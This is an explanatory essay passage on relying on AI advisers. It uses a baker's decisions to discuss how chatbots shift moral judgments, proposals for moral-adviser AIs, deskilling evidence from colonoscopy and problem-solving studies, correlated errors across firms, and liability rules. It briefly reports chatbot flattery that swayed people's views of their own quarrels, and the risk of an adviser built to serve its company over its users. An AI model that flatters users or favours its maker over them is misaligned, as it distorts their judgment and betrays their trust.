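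Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that following advice is not in itself a loss of control. A patient who trusts a good doctor may be acting entirely on her own values. The baker can protect her values by writing down what she wants from the shop before she asks for advice, and rereading it every few months. She should also write the first draft of any letter that matters to her, and ask the adviser only to comment on it.

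### Advisers on right and wrong

Chatbots can change moral judgements as well as factual ones. In the *Science* experiments on flattery, they changed how people judged their own quarrels. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, had participants read an argument by ChatGPT for or against sacrificing one person to save five, then asked them whether the sacrifice was right. Their answers leaned towards the argument even when they knew ChatGPT had written it, and most believed they would have answered the same way without it.

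One response is to build an adviser that starts from the user's own values. *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) adapts the philosopher Roderick Firth's idea of a judge who knows all the facts and has no bias. The proposed adviser would aim to be as consistent as that judge but take its principles from the user, who would either state them or answer questions from which the software could work them out. The adviser would then collect the relevant facts and rank the user's options by how well they fitted those principles.

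If the baker cares about hens, for example, the adviser could check how each egg supplier keeps them, which she doesn't have time to do herself. Its recommendation would always take the form "if these are your principles, buy these eggs."

One objection is that such an adviser would serve a cruel person just as well. Giubilini and Savulescu would therefore add basic moral filters to stop it from recommending acts such as killing or stealing. They accept that it would then be unreliable in the rare cases where stealing is justified, such as to save someone from starving. They also argue that surprising advice can help people revise their principles. Someone who believes in always doing the most good might learn that this means giving away half her income, and decide she doesn't hold the principle so strictly.

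*Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* objects that people's values often change and that people don't always recognise their own values. At 30, the baker may tell the adviser that growth matters most, and at 45 still be getting advice based on that.

In 2020, Lara and Deckers proposed a different kind of assistant, modelled on Socrates. Lara's *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* describes how it would keep questioning the user so that she learned to test her own moral beliefs. According to *AI Moral Enhancement*, it would also supply facts, check her logic and assess whether her conclusion was ethically plausible. That last task lets the designers' values influence her again. Even a question can steer her, since asking the baker "What would your children say?" may lead to a different decision than asking "What would your staff say?"

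An adviser that applies her values suits choices like the eggs, where she knows what she cares about but lacks the facts. An adviser that asks her questions is better when she has the facts but doesn't know what she wants, such as when deciding whether to dismiss a slow but loyal employee. Questioning takes longer, but she will understand her reasons when she has to explain them to the employee.

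### Losing the ability to work without help

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to mark suspicious spots on the screen. The system ran only on some days, so the researchers could compare 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors were very experienced, but the share of examinations in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

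*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the published objections. The two groups of patients differed, and the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. There was also no clear fall in the number of adenomas per examination or in the detection of advanced ones. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found 31% lower odds of detection. But they had no comparison group, so they couldn't rule out a seasonal effect or some other change at the centres.

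*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no such loss. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
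| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's detection rate clearly changed after AI. For the experienced doctors, the 95% range for the change ran from 24% lower odds of detection to 12% higher, so a modest loss is still possible.

The two studies can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any loss may be temporary. The AI also gave Norway's experienced doctors no clear benefit, so they had little reason to depend on it. Pedersen and colleagues cite another study, by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' unaided detection held steady after they began using AI, but that study lasted three years, and the doctors may have improved with practice in that time.

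Even if doctors do lose skill, a clinic may still find more adenomas by using AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points. If doctors detect adenomas in 36.5% of patients with AI, and their detection rate without it falls from 28.4% to 22.4%, the clinic finds adenomas in more patients than it did before AI as long as it uses AI in at least 43% of examinations. If AI doesn't improve detection, as some studies of everyday practice suggest, any loss of skill is a harm with no benefit to offset it.

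Experiments give firmer evidence of cause, though over much shorter periods. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some people an AI assistant for a set of fraction problems, then removed it without warning. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems, while those who had worked alone solved 74%. However, the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, and AI could have helped weak participants pass that check. In a second experiment, they selected participants using a test taken before anyone received AI, and the gap shrank to 71% versus 77%.

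In that experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so asking for answers may not have caused the whole difference. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People requested more help when it cost them less, and those who requested it did worse once it was no longer available.

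These experiments mostly show that people miss out on practice when an AI does the work, but they can't show that someone with 20 years' experience loses her skills. In programming, a meta-analysis described in *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) found that AI raised output but had no significant effect on learning. In the paper's own experiment with 704 people, some participants saw regular feedback on how much help they had requested and what that meant for their learning. The feedback roughly halved the odds that they would ask for a complete answer, and it improved their results on a later test without AI. Awarding more points for independent work made no clear difference.

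The baker might not notice her skill fading. In the earlier example with independent errors, she was typically off by 20 points, the adviser by 10 and the best combination by about 9. If her error grows to 30 through lack of practice, the combination is still off by only about 9.5. She finds out when the adviser is unavailable or badly wrong and her own estimate is off by 30 points instead of 20.

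She only has to keep the skills she would need at short notice or uses to catch the adviser's mistakes, such as judging whether a sales forecast is plausible. She could work out the flour order without help one week a month and compare that week's waste with the other weeks'.

### The same mistake in a thousand firms

Suppose each of 1,000 firms has a 10% chance of getting mistaken advice that costs it 40,000. If the mistakes are independent, about 100 firms will lose money, nearly always between 80 and 120, and the expected total loss is 4 million. If all the firms use one adviser that makes the same mistake for everyone, the expected total loss is still 4 million, but there is a 10% chance that every firm loses money and a 90% chance that none does.

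The shared mistake does more harm once failures make each other worse. Bakeries that close together have to sell their ovens into a flooded market, and their bank may stop lending. Say each failure costs every other failed firm an extra 40:

| | Independent mistakes | One shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Expected direct loss | 4 million | 4 million |
| Expected extra loss | 0.4 million | 4 million |
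| Expected total | 4.4 million | 8 million |
| Total in a bad year | About 5 million to 6 million | 80 million |

The extra loss grows with the number of pairs of failed firms, so ten times as many failures cause about 100 times the extra loss. Because the shared mistake happens only one time in ten, the expected extra loss is ten times as high.

A shared adviser can still be the better choice if it is accurate enough. In this example, its expected total loss falls to 4.4 million if it makes the mistake 5.5% of the time instead of 10%. Its developer can also correct the mistake for everyone at once. But a bank that lends to all 1,000 firms may reasonably prefer a predictable loss of 4.4 million to a 5.5% chance of losing 80 million.

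Advice can also become wrong because too many people follow it. If a town has room for one more bakery, an adviser could correctly give any single baker a 70% chance of success there. If it tells ten bakers the same thing and they all sign leases, most of them will fail.

The baker should therefore ask how many others might be getting the same suggestion, and check with the council for planned openings. A chain can try a new recommendation in 20 shops before the other 180 follow it. A bank can ask borrowers which adviser they used and limit how much it lends for plans based on any one system's advice.

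### Who answers for bad advice

In the United States, an investment adviser owes clients a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The adviser must put their interests ahead of his own and disclose conflicts such as commissions. These duties depend on the service, so a firm that sells automated investment advice generally owes them too. Lawyers and doctors have comparable duties, and a client harmed by a professional's carelessness can sue. But some human advisers don't owe such duties to the people they advise. A letting agent who recommends premises to the baker, for example, usually works for the landlord.

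A company that offers an all-purpose chatbot has no general duty of loyalty to its users. Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules against favouring the company, but the companies can rewrite these policies. In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller (2023) suggest certifying AI advisers much as professional bodies certify human ones, because a company could design an adviser to serve its own interests. They say that Norway's financial sector has begun to do this.

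A business can be liable for what its chatbot tells customers. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It is much easier to prove that a chatbot made a false statement about the airline's own prices than that it gave a poor forecast about a bakery.

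Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to over-rely on a system's output), interpret the output correctly and override it. Organisations that use these systems must assign the oversight to people with the right training and authority. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

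Article 14 would probably cover a bank's system for scoring the baker's personal credit, but not the AI adviser she consults about opening a second shop. Awareness is also weak protection, because a general warning can make people reject good advice along with bad.

The EU's revised product liability rules, which cover products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. They let people claim for injury, damaged property and lost data without proving that the maker was careless. They don't cover purely financial losses, so they wouldn't help the baker recover her 40,000. She owes the rent because she signed the lease, no matter who recommended it.

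An accountant she pays remains answerable for his advice even if he relies on an AI, which is one reason to pay him for a decision of this size. A firm should name one person to answer for each important decision and give that person enough time to check the advice. It should also keep a record of the advice and specify in its contract with the supplier who pays for which errors.

### Experts and maps

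People have always relied on doctors, lawyers and maps, and most are better off for it. Erler and Müller describe AI advisers as the logical next step from tools like GPS. Sharma and colleagues argue that someone who can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill but not control over her life, because she can still go where she wants. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* adds that, overall, research on earlier technologies gives reason to doubt that AI will leave people less capable.

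The comparison holds for much of what the baker asks. If an adviser predicts flour prices well, the baker loses little by forgetting how to predict them herself, because she still chooses what to bake and a bad forecast shows up within weeks.

The comparison with a map fails when the adviser helps to choose the destination. An AI adviser can suggest that a driver would be happier in another town, or change its advice to suit her mood, which a map can't do. The driver discovers a missing road when she reaches it, but the baker may need years to learn that her lease was a mistake. An AI adviser also differs from a doctor, who has passed examinations and owes duties to the patient. The patient can get a second opinion from someone with different training, whereas the baker's second chatbot may have learned from much the same text as the first.

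Navigation apps and human experts have some of the same faults as AI advisers. Apps can send thousands of drivers down the same side street, and doctors have sometimes shared a mistaken belief for decades. People learned to manage those faults through licensing, second opinions and road signs that don't depend on the app. When the baker asks an AI about her second shop, she has few such protections and has to arrange her own.
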